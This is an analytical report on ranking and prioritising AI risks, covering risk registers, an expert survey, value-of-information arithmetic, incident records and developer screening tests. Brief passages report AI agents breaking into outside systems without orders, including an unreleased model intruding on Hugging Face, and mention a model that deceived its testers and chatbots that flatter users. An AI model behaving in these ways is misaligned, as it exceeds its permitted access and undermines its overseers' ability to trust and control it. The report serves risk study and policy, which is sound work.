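| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 5 | Over 25% | Catastrophic |

The impact score depends on the most severe consequences across seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The pandemic scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact, which puts it among the most serious risks in the register.

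Fixing a worst case keeps officials from estimating the probability of scenarios that differ widely in severity. But the score covers only one version of each risk. Suppose the reasonable worst case for a type of cyberattack has a 1% chance of happening and would cost £10 billion, for an expected loss of £100 million. If the same type of attack also has a 40% chance of causing a £500 million loss, that milder version has a higher expected loss, £200 million, but the worst-case score leaves it out.

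The scales are also coarse. Each of the middle likelihood bands spans a factor of five, so one risk can be almost five times as likely as another with the same score. This may be as much precision as the evidence allows, but it means the register sorts risks into groups rather than a strict order.

Officials assess accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious acts, such as terrorism and cyberattacks, over only two, because malicious threats can change much faster. This is sensible, but it makes the two kinds of risk harder to compare. If an attack has a 10% chance of happening within two years and the rate stays constant, it has about a 23% chance within five. An attack may therefore be more likely than an accident in the same likelihood band when both are measured over the same period.

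A score can also change because analysts study the risk more carefully. In the 2026 edition, officials raised the impact of a water supply failure to "catastrophic" after further analysis indicated much greater effects on essential services than they had expected. Any first attempt at ranking AI risks probably contains errors of a similar size.

The register has a different purpose from a research agenda. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* calls it a planning tool, not a prediction. According to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, which accompanied an earlier edition, the government looks for a representative range of risks rather than trying to list every one, so that planners can prepare for consequences that many risks share. A hospital needs a backup generator whether a storm or hackers cut the power. This kind of planning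 deliberately sets aside the cause, which someone studying AI risk usually needs to know about.

The grid does not include AI itself, which the government treats as a "chronic" risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, and the UK government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025) covers 26 of them. Officials responsible for a sudden emergency must still show how chronic risks could make it worse, so the main ranking captures AI only where it contributes to a sudden event. The guide gives the example of AI making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The science and technology department also has its own AI risk register, which includes scenarios of losing control of AI, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*.

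### The MIT survey of 272 experts

The survey by Saeri and colleagues is the most detailed source for ranking AI risks against each other. Earlier surveys mostly covered the danger from AI as a whole, and few compared different kinds of AI risk.

To qualify, an expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

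This was a Delphi study with three rounds from September to November 2025. The experts saw one another's anonymized reasons, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

Saeri and colleagues defined five levels of severity across ten areas of harm. Three of those areas give a sense of the scale:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | No injuries, or minor ones | Under $10,000 | No violations, or minor ones |
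| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

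For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among the five levels to show how likely each was between 2025 and 2030. They did this first assuming "business as usual", in which governments and organisations continue what they already do but add no new measures against AI risks. They then did it again assuming "pragmatic mitigations", in which governments and organisations make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

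Under business as usual, the average probability of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Mitigation lowered the expected severity of every risk, but the probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% for five risks and didn't fall below 5% for any. Even exposure to toxic content therefore had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, although one expert on that subject thought toxic content alone was unlikely to cause one.

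### The order depends on the measure

Saeri and colleagues choose their five most severe risks by mean severity on a scale from 1 to 5. Sorting by the chance of catastrophe gives a different order, and the order changes again if we assume mitigation. The table shows their five risks and AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones.

| Risk | Mean severity, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
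|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% |
| AI misalignment | Outside the top five | About 17% | 9% |

False information is in the top five and misalignment isn't, even though the experts gave misalignment a higher chance of catastrophe. This is because mean severity also counts the middle of the scale. For example, one expert on discrimination put 70 points on "substantial", 30 on "severe" and none on "catastrophic". The resulting mean severity is 3.3, not far below the most severe risks on the list.

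Mean severity is also a poor measure of expected harm, because each level stands for losses many times larger than the one below. Suppose one risk is certain to cause substantial harm, while another has an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. Both have a mean severity of 3, but the first would cause at most $100 million in losses, while the second has an expected loss of at least $50 billion. To rank risks by expected harm, analysts should use the full severity distributions, or at least the chance of catastrophe.

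The differences within the top five are too small and uncertain to justify basing a decision on which came first. Only 0.05 points separate the highest mean severity from the fifth highest, and the uncertainty ranges for their chances of catastrophe overlap. The 95% interval runs from 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and from 12.0% to 21.6% for competitive dynamics.

Mitigation changes the order more clearly. The chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics, the pressure on companies and countries to release AI systems too quickly, drops from 16.6% to 7%. Environmental harm isn't among the five most severe risks under business as usual, but with mitigation its chance of catastrophe is 12%, the same as for weapons and dangerous capabilities. Fewer people rated environmental harm than any other risk. Inequality and unemployment is still above 10%, at 11%.

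MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online companion to the survey, lets readers sort the risks by these measures or by how much mitigation helps. Competitive dynamics would rank near the top by the size of the reduction, a measure that might suit someone deciding where known remedies would do the most good. It would rank much lower by the risk that remains after mitigation, which someone looking for gaps in those remedies might use instead.

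The order changed again when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to choose the three risks that concerned them most, including risks outside their expertise. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization at 23.5%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may be more salient to people outside the field, or that the experts were weighing concerns that the severity scale didn't fully capture.

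### Can 18 risks each have a 10% chance of catastrophe?

If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

$$1 - 0.9^{18} \approx 0.85$$

Even with mitigation, 24 independent risks at 5% each would give about a 71% chance that at least one occurs. Saeri and colleagues don't claim a figure like this. They did not ask for the combined probability, and they warn that catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If 85% is too high, the risks must overlap or be strongly correlated, or the individual estimates must be too high.

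The categories overlap. Peter Slattery, one of the survey's co-authors, told Burnham in *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts* that competitive dynamics is "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a company racing a competitor releases a poorly tested model and terrorists use it to make a deadly pathogen, experts could count the deaths in four of the 18 estimates: competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks.

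Risks that don't overlap can still have a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI develops in a dangerous direction. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, none of them does. Each risk then has a 10% chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is only about 20%.

However much the risks overlap or correlate, the chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one. The panel's estimate for dangerous capabilities alone was 21.5%, so anyone who accepts that figure has to accept at least a one-in-five chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030.

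The bar for a catastrophe is lower in money than in lives. Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it to $100 billion after a pilot test, partly because some risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year. One expert on discrimination thought it would be hard to keep the annual cost of AI bias below $20 billion with practical measures. At that rate, losses would reach $100 billion in five years without any single event that most people would call a catastrophe. Such a slow loss and the deaths of a million people both count as level 5, so a ranking by chance of catastrophe can put very different harms side by side.

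It's also unclear what some experts were comparing the harm with. One asked whether the survey wanted the total harm or only the difference from a world without AI. The expert's example was a statistical formula that overestimates some patients' kidney function, so that fewer of them get transplants and some die waiting. If the realistic alternative is an expensive blood test that their insurance wouldn't cover, the formula's total harm may be much larger than the harm it adds. An expert who reports total harm will give higher numbers than one who reports only added harm.

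The combined figures can look odd even if each expert is consistent, because each rated only some of the risks and nobody had to reconcile all 18 estimates. A future survey could test whether individual experts are consistent by asking each one for the chance of at least one catastrophe from any cause and comparing the answer with their estimates for the separate risks.

### How reliable are the experts?

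There are several reasons to think the estimates are too high. The panelists were specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and research on long-range forecasts has found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than the best forecasters do. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it, and participants rated the risks they worked on. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems.

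Saeri and colleagues also compare their results with other forecasts, but the comparisons are weak evidence of whether the results are accurate. Forecasting tournaments have estimated probabilities of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for much larger catastrophes, such as one that kills 800 million people. The researchers also say their figures agree with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude". That would be true even if the panel estimated 15% and the forecasters estimated 2%, a difference large enough to change most decisions.

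Different people rated each risk, so the survey can't separate how dangerous a risk is from the outlook of the people who study it. If those who study misalignment are more pessimistic by temperament than those who study false information, misalignment will rank higher than it should. The ranking might still be useful if all the probabilities were too high, provided they were inflated equally, because the order would stay the same.

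The published figures are also averages, which a few extreme answers can raise a lot. If four experts put the probability of catastrophe at 2% and a fifth puts it at 50%, the average is 11.6%. Saeri and colleagues report that the experts disagreed sharply about this probability. The experts disagreed more about risks such as misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralization, which have no historical frequencies to guide an estimate, than about risks with a record of incidents, such as cybercrime. Several of the top-ranked risks are therefore among the hardest to estimate.

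A low rank can also be misleading. Experts gave the welfare of AI systems low ratings, but the severity scale covered only harm to people and institutions. Several experts said their answers reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues left the topic out of their main charts and warned readers not to conclude that the experts thought it unimportant.

The earlier *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021) asked researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and say which scenario was most likely responsible. The 75 who answered also disagreed considerably, and most were very uncertain about their own estimates. Asking more experts may therefore measure the disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

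Experts can do better on narrower questions. The reviewer who caught SaferAI's three falsified probabilities was judging steps in a familiar kind of attack and could compare them with past cases. Nobody can check an estimate of authoritarian lock-in that way.

The doubts matter most when someone measures the numbers against an absolute standard. Saeri and colleagues say that many risk frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable, citing American dam safety guidelines. But engineers have records of past dam failures, and the panel had nothing comparable for most of its 24 risks. The survey gives good reason to look at these risks more closely, but it is much weaker evidence that any one of them has a more than 10% chance of causing catastrophe. Slattery describes the survey's purpose modestly, telling Burnham that experts think these risks are "worth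 paying attention to now".

### Why the largest expected harm may not deserve study first

Even a perfect ranking would show only how much harm is at stake. A research team also needs to know how much of that harm its work could prevent. A simple formula is

$$\text{Value of study} = E \times q \times r$$

where *E* is the expected harm, *q* is the chance that the study finds something useful, and *r* is the share of the harm that the finding would remove.

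Suppose scenario X has an expected harm of 20, and a year of study has a 5% chance of finding a way to reduce it by 20%. The value of the study is 20 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.2. Scenario Y has an expected harm of 10, but the same amount of study has a 30% chance of finding a way to halve it, so the value of studying Y is 10 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 1.5. Studying Y is therefore worth more than seven times as much as studying X, even though X has twice the expected harm.

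The two fractions, *q* and *r*, together measure tractability, which is how much progress a given amount of work is likely to make. Saeri and colleagues didn't try to measure this, and the drop between their two sets of estimates may not reflect it. They give three possible reasons why the estimates for the riskiest items fell most: the experts may have thought those risks easier to reduce, assumed that work on them was already under way, or started from higher numbers that had further to fall. Each expert may also have imagined a different set of policies, because the phrase "pragmatic mitigations" was vague.

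Low tractability is not a reason to ignore a scenario. If research is unlikely to find a remedy for a very harmful scenario, a government might still restrict the systems that could cause it or help society prepare for the damage. Saeri and colleagues mention both options for catastrophic risks that nobody knows how to mitigate.

The number of people already working on a scenario also matters, a factor researchers call neglectedness. Suppose ten teams are studying Y, and each has an independent 30% chance of finding the same remedy. An eleventh team makes a difference only if the other ten all fail, which has about a 3% chance of happening, so the value of its work falls from 1.5 to about 0.04. If nobody is studying X, the new team should now choose X, even though neither scenario has become more or less dangerous.

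Neglect alone is weak evidence that a scenario deserves attention. Researchers may have neglected it because it was unfashionable, or because they looked at it and found nothing they could do about it. An analyst should try to find out the reason before counting neglect in the scenario's favour.

A study that finds no remedy can also be valuable if it changes a decision. Suppose a safeguard costs 4 and would prevent a harm of 100. An analyst thinks there is a 10% chance that the mechanism behind the scenario is real. If it is real, the harm has a 30% chance of happening, and otherwise it can't happen. The expected harm is 100 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 3, less than the safeguard costs, so a government wouldn't buy the safeguard. If a study showed that the mechanism was real, the expected harm would rise to 100 × 0.3 = 30, and the government would buy it.

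Suppose a study could show for certain whether the mechanism is real. There is a 10% chance that it is, in which case the government would spend 4 to prevent an expected harm of 30, a gain of 26. The study is therefore worth 10% of 26, or 2.6, which economists call the value of information, before subtracting the study's own cost.

A well-understood scenario might instead have a 20% chance of causing the same harm of 100, and the same safeguard might work against it at the same price. Its expected harm is 20, so the government should buy the safeguard at once, and a study that only confirmed the 20% would be worth nothing. The scenario with an expected harm of 3 is therefore the better one to study, even though the case for acting on it is weaker.

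The formula still includes expected harm, *E*, but it also requires estimates of *q* and *r*. These may be even less reliable than the probabilities in the MIT survey, because it's hard to predict what research will find. A team can still write down what it hopes to learn and who would act differently as a result, and drop the study if it can't name anyone.

### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

A common objection to ranking by expected harm is that analysts would spend all their time on the most extreme scenarios anyone could invent, because those would always rank first. If an event would prevent ten million billion future lives and has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening, its expected harm is ten million lives, far more than the 2,000 deaths in the example at the start of this section.

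Nobody can tell a one-in-a-billion chance from a much smaller one. The expected loss in this example is 10,000 lives at one in a trillion, and ten lives at one in a million billion. The scenario can therefore rank above every ordinary danger or below a single bad road accident, depending almost entirely on a guess, because no evidence favours one probability over the others.

The argument can also count against studying a scenario. If someone claims that studying it has a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving humanity, someone else can claim that the study might give a reckless person the idea and help cause the disaster. Without evidence that one outcome is more likely than the other, these claims give no reason to study the scenario or to avoid it.

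Considering tractability reduces the problem further. A scenario with no evidence usually offers nothing to experiment on and has no experts with relevant experience, so the chance of learning anything useful is also small. Multiplying an enormous expected harm by that chance can give a modest value for studying the scenario. But a large enough harm can outweigh any fixed discount, so some analysts may want a firmer limit.

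The simplest limit is to leave out anything below a minimum probability. The British government does something similar when it excludes highly unlikely extremes from its worst cases. But the result depends on how finely an analyst divides the scenarios. A risk with a 1% chance of happening would pass a threshold of one in 100,000, but if it were split into 10,000 equally likely versions, each would have a one-in-a-million chance and all would be left out. An analyst who uses a threshold should apply it to the whole group before splitting it. Someone who distrusts all the probabilities can use a rule that doesn't need them, such as minimax regret, which picks the option that would leave the least to regret in the worst case.

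The problem of tiny probabilities has little to do with the main current disagreements about AI risk. The MIT panel's estimates of catastrophe ran from about 5% to 21.5%. Someone who thinks those figures are a hundred times too high would still put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities at about 0.2% over five years. If that catastrophe killed a million people, the expected harm would be about 2,000 deaths, and a government would have ordinary reasons to take the risk seriously.

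## Starting from harms that have already occurred

Analysts who distrust guessed probabilities can start with harms that AI has already helped to cause. They can then learn from the record much of what they would have to assume if they ranked scenarios by expected harm, including how the harm happens and whom it hurts.

Analysts can learn a lot from a single failure. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor and published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a hospital tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alerts. One input in its training data was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it was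 partly predicting diagnoses that doctors had already made.

An analyst who starts from a harm that has already occurred doesn't have to invent the mechanism. Suppose a hospital group buys a tool in 2027 to predict kidney failure, and the training data include a blood test that doctors order only when they already suspect the condition. Anyone with the list of inputs can check for this flaw, and the hospitals can count the patients the tool missed. If the flaw isn't there, the analyst drops the scenario after a few days' work.

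Regulation is also easier to justify when a harm has known victims. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone who thinks rogue AI is a fantasy can still accept a rule about sepsis tools, and regulators could introduce new trading curbs after the Flash Crash without first settling arguments about the future of AI.

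### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor call AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet. They expect it to change the economy profoundly, but over decades, because companies have to turn new methods into products and then people and organisations have to change how they work. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to show up in productivity figures because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines. Benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, not when a laboratory develops it, so society should have many chances to step in.

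Narayanan and Kapoor think probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a proper foundation. Insurers can price car cover from past accidents, and poker players can work out the odds from a precise model of the game, but Narayanan and Kapoor see neither a useful set of similar past events nor a precise model for AI risk. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude.

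Some analysts call a risk "speculative" if its true size may be zero and further research could settle whether it is. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled which. A 10% estimate for nuclear war within a decade is different because it mostly reflects uncertainty about how events might unfold, which more observation is unlikely to settle.

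They consider catastrophic misalignment by far the most speculative of the risks they discuss. They doubt that any organisation would give great power to a system that hadn't first behaved sensibly in smaller jobs. If someone asked a robot to fetch paperclips quickly and it stole them, its makers would shut it down and redesign it.

Although research could settle a speculative risk under this definition, Narayanan and Kapoor would put new research money into questions that matter more if AI is a normal technology, such as how criminals actually use AI. They say that if they are right about AI, bias, job losses, inequality and concentrated power matter far more than the catastrophic risks. Their evidence comes from AI and from the history of technology, including the harsh working conditions and exploitation that the Industrial Revolution brought.

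But they don't want governments to rely entirely on this forecast. They prefer resilience (a society's capacity to take a shock and keep working) to nonproliferation (limiting who can obtain powerful AI). For example, email filters and staff training work against phishing whether a person or a model wrote the message. To guard against biological weapons, they would put the controls on buying and screening materials.

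In "AI as Normal Technology," Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor sort resilience policies into four groups. They expect three of the groups, which include protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government and setting up early warning systems, to help however AI develops. The fourth includes releasing powerful models openly, which they admit could make a superintelligent system harder to control. This part of their advice therefore depends on their forecast that AI will be a normal technology.

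Critics, especially the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario describes rapid progress towards superintelligence, have asked Narayanan and Kapoor for dated scenarios. They reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that 2027 will look much like 2025, and that they see no point in describing 2035 or 2045. They think people and institutions could still bring about radically different futures, and they warn against "the false comfort of prediction".

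Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that social effects are harder to predict than technology. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the *AI 2027* team, published a forecast in 2021 that was very accurate about AI systems but, as he later conceded, mostly wrong about their effects on society. Most observers didn't expect chatbot companions to become so common, or foresee "AI psychosis", which Narayanan and Kapoor link to chatbots that flatter their users. In September 2025 they wrote that the widely predicted use of AI to manipulate elections had not happened.

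These surprises are a good argument for resilience, but they give analysts little reason to choose scenarios from past incidents, since no list of those would have included AI psychosis before the first cases occurred. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

### From records to scenarios

Google DeepMind's *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) starts with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, catalogued by Google's threat intelligence group, and narrows them to a short list. The paper's examples of these attempts are mostly single steps, such as looking up known software flaws, asking for more persuasive fraudulent emails or adding encryption to malware.

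The researchers combined this catalogue with records of past breaches. They favoured attacks that were common, did serious damage and seemed likely to benefit from AI, and chose the seven types that SaferAI later used as its starting point. These are phishing, malware, denial of service, intercepting messages between two parties, sending hostile commands to a website's database, exploiting software flaws that the makers don't yet know about, and planting malicious scripts in web pages.

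Several of the historical examples predate today's chatbots, such as the Stuxnet attack of 2010 and the WannaCry ransomware of 2017. The evidence for each scenario is therefore that the attack has done damage before, usually without AI, and that attackers have tried to use AI for similar steps. Even together, these facts don't show that AI has made the whole attack more harmful.

To find out where AI might matter, Rodriguez and colleagues divided a cyberattack into seven stages, from researching the target to achieving the attacker's aim. They used timelines of real breaches and experts' cost estimates to find the costly bottlenecks. Finding an unknown software flaw, for example, can take an expert months. If AI did much of that work, attackers who can't afford an expert could attempt the attack. The researchers compare their method to measuring inflation. They would track the cost of a "basket"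 of typical attacks as AI improves, and update the basket as attackers change their habits.

The researchers then gave an AI model 50 security challenges related to the bottlenecks. The model, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, solved 11 of them, including one of the 12 hardest. It succeeded on 40% of the tasks about avoiding detection but only about 6% of those about exploiting software flaws, the skill that much of the earlier testing had focused on. These scores are for a model from early 2025 and can't be used to judge current ones. But an analyst can reuse the method, and the difference between the two success rates is a good reason to test the neglected stages too.

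The record has gaps that analysis can't fill. One of its main sources covered the use of Gemini by known hacking groups from more than 20 countries. That source can't show how often groups that Google hadn't identified use AI, and it is a poor guide to attackers who prefer other companies' models. The record's entries also start with a human attacker, so they would not have led anyone to expect the 2026 incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems without an attacker's orders.

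### What incident databases leave out

Public databases cover a wider range of harms. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the OECD runs a similar monitor. Both rely heavily on news reports. Narayanan and Kapoor value the AI Incident Database but warn that its entries reflect the selective and biased way incidents become news.

Suppose in one year scammers use cloned voices to defraud 1,000 people, and driverless cars injure ten. If reporters cover 1% of the frauds and all of the injuries, a database built from news reports will contain ten of each. If reporters then lose interest in cloned voices and cover half as many cases, fraud will seem to have fallen by half even if just as many people lost money. The database is useful for finding kinds of harm that an analyst hadn't thought of, but its totals are weak evidence of how common each kind is or whether it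 is growing.

News reports also favour harms that happen at a specific time and have an obvious cause. Investigators can usually work out whether a car was at fault in a crash, but experts still disagree about how much harm social media algorithms do, despite years of research. A list of incidents will therefore include plenty of crashes but little about slow harms such as a gradual loss of trust, even though Narayanan and Kapoor consider harms of this kind among the most important. They recommend requiring organisations to report harmful events, which would make the record depend less on journalists, but someone would still have to notice the harm and connect it to AI.

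### When a new capability has no record

A bigger problem is that records of past harm can't include harm from a capability that nobody has had yet. In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the *AI 2027* team objects to giving "speculative" risks low priority and to the idea that society shouldn't prepare for risks that aren't immediate enough. An attack may be missing from the record because it is unappealing or well defended against, or because nobody has had the means to try it.

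The difference affects how much reassurance an analyst can take from a quiet period. If the chance of an event is the same every year, ten years without one rule out an annual chance above about 26%, at the usual 95% level of confidence:

$$(1-p)^{10} = 0.05 \quad \Rightarrow \quad p \approx 0.26$$

If the necessary capability existed only in the last of those years, only that one year without the harm counts as evidence. The same calculation then rules out only an annual chance above 95%, so the record is almost no help in estimating the risk.

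Narayanan and Kapoor argue that new capabilities don't cause great harm immediately, because organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes would be serious, and a system that behaves badly in a minor role shouldn't get a major one. If they are right, analysts will usually have a record of small failures to study before large ones happen.

This is a reasonable expectation for hospitals and banks, which have regulators and can be sued. It is less convincing for misuse, because a criminal doesn't need a regulator's approval or a long trial period. There, Narayanan and Kapoor rely mainly on defences outside the model, such as email filters and checks on who buys dangerous materials. These can work even if past harms gave no warning, but only if someone has built them in time. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a critical essay from 2026, accepts that effects may arrive gradually at first and that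 Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may be right, but denies that a gradual start makes AI continuous with earlier technologies.

### Testing one step in a laboratory

An analyst can also study a harm that has not yet occurred by testing whether people have the means to cause it. There is no recorded case of an amateur using a chatbot to make a dangerous virus, but researchers can safely test some of the steps involved, such as whether AI helps beginners do the laboratory work.

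In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' filters for dangerous requests were turned off. Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025, on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and used a virus that isn't known to cause disease.

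The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to tell whether AI made a difference. The 95% range for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

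The other results suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, and more of its members reached each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They added this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the main comparison, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

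The participants' experience helps explain the small benefit. The models gave useful step-by-step help with growing cells but often made mistakes when helping with DNA assembly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more were not clearly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to examine this.

The trial also provided a rare chance to check forecasts against results. In a companion study, specialists and forecasters with strong records predicted that 12% of people would complete the central tasks without AI and 27% with it. Both figures were much too high, and the trial showed no sign of such a large gap. An analyst who had used those forecasts in a risk model would have started with a baseline roughly twice the correct one and probably overestimated the uplift.

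But the trial covers only one part of the scenario. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they practised the tasks separately instead of carrying out a whole project. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A small uplift could also matter a great deal if the harm is large enough. If 2,000 people attempted an attack and one in 1,000 would succeed without AI, we would expect two successes. If AI multiplied the success rate by 2.6, near the top of the trial's range, we would expect about five.

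The result also depends on the models available in mid-2025. Participants got access to GPT-5 only on 7 August, about two weeks before the end, and to Claude Opus 4.1 in the final week. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with DNA, and Hong and colleagues point to specialised biology systems that had already reduced such errors. Better answers might not help as much with tasks that depend on manual skill. The net effect can't be determined from this trial, so analysts should treat it as a baseline for mid-2025 and repeat the test with newer models, preferably with more people or easier intermediate goals.

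### Do extreme scenarios distract from present harms?

Another reason some people give for starting from existing harms is that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people whom AI is hurting now. If they are right, publishing an extreme scenario would do some harm even if the scenario were sound.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in survey experiments and found no such effect on the public. People who encountered apocalyptic warnings about AI remained concerned about its present dangers. In a post reproduced in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, Hoes gave the sample size as 10,800 and wrote that people consistently put bias, misinformation and job losses ahead of "sci-fi doom", a phrase that suggests she was not trying to promote the extreme scenarios. In the University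 of Zurich's account of the study, she concludes only that discussing long-term risks doesn't automatically make people less alert to present ones.

This is good evidence against a simple version of the worry, that people have a fixed amount of concern and each new danger uses some of it up. It is much weaker evidence about research budgets, which are limited. A member of the public can worry about both biased hiring software and extinction, but an analyst who spends a year studying one can't spend that year studying the other.

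Public concern matters more to someone who needs support for a new rule. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about extinction have failed to produce lasting public mobilisation, while concern rises when messages emphasise nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to relationships or mental health. That may be useful advice for a campaign, but the scenario that most needs study could still be one that doesn't move the public.

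Narayanan, Kapoor and members of the *AI 2027* team still expected very different futures in 2025, but they published a joint statement in Asterisk on what they agreed on, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Some of the policies in Narayanan and Kapoor's original essay, such as protecting whistleblowers and requiring reports of harmful events, could be useful in either future. They could help a hospital employee report a faulty sepsis tool or an AI company's employee report a model that had deceived its testers.

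## Screening tests used by AI developers and regulators

AI companies test new models before release so they can act before harm occurs, which means they can't wait for a record of harm to decide what to test for. Because they also can't test for everything, they need a short list of dangers that their staff can measure in a model and act on. OpenAI and some other developers use a screening test to draw up this list, and the EU has its own version for the most advanced models.

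### The case for a short list

Serious testing takes many people and a lot of time. The trial of beginners doing laboratory work had 153 participants and still couldn't settle whether AI helped with one part of one scenario. Suppose a company has 100 weeks of specialists' time and a proper assessment takes 20 weeks. It can assess five risks properly, or it can give about four weeks to each of the 24 subdomains in the MIT AI Risk Repository and perhaps learn nothing useful about any of them.

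A short list also lets a company plan its response before a launch date is close. OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which now contains its screening test, in December 2023, when its models were far from the most dangerous capabilities on the list. On 7 August 2026, the company determined that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's highest level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days later, reports that work involving Astra then needed the strictest security, that the company monitored the model whenever it used tools, and that a significant number of research tasks stayed on hold until they met the new standard.

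The testers needed to know what Astra could do, which is a much easier question than those the MIT panel faced. They did not have to agree first on the probability of a catastrophic cyberattack.

The framework was only part of the reason OpenAI slowed down. OpenAI also cited a recent incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But a company with no written threshold could have spent those weeks arguing about whether Astra's abilities were alarming enough to matter.

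### OpenAI's five criteria

The test itself comes from version 2 of the framework, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI gives a capability its closest attention if the capability creates a risk that meets all five of these criteria:

1. **Plausible:** analysts can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, would enable severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** the company can build or adopt tests of capability that closely track the potential for that harm.
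3. **Severe:** at least one plausible threat model in the area leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new:** nobody could already bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or for that cost, using the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or it becomes inevitable because there is no feasible remedy.

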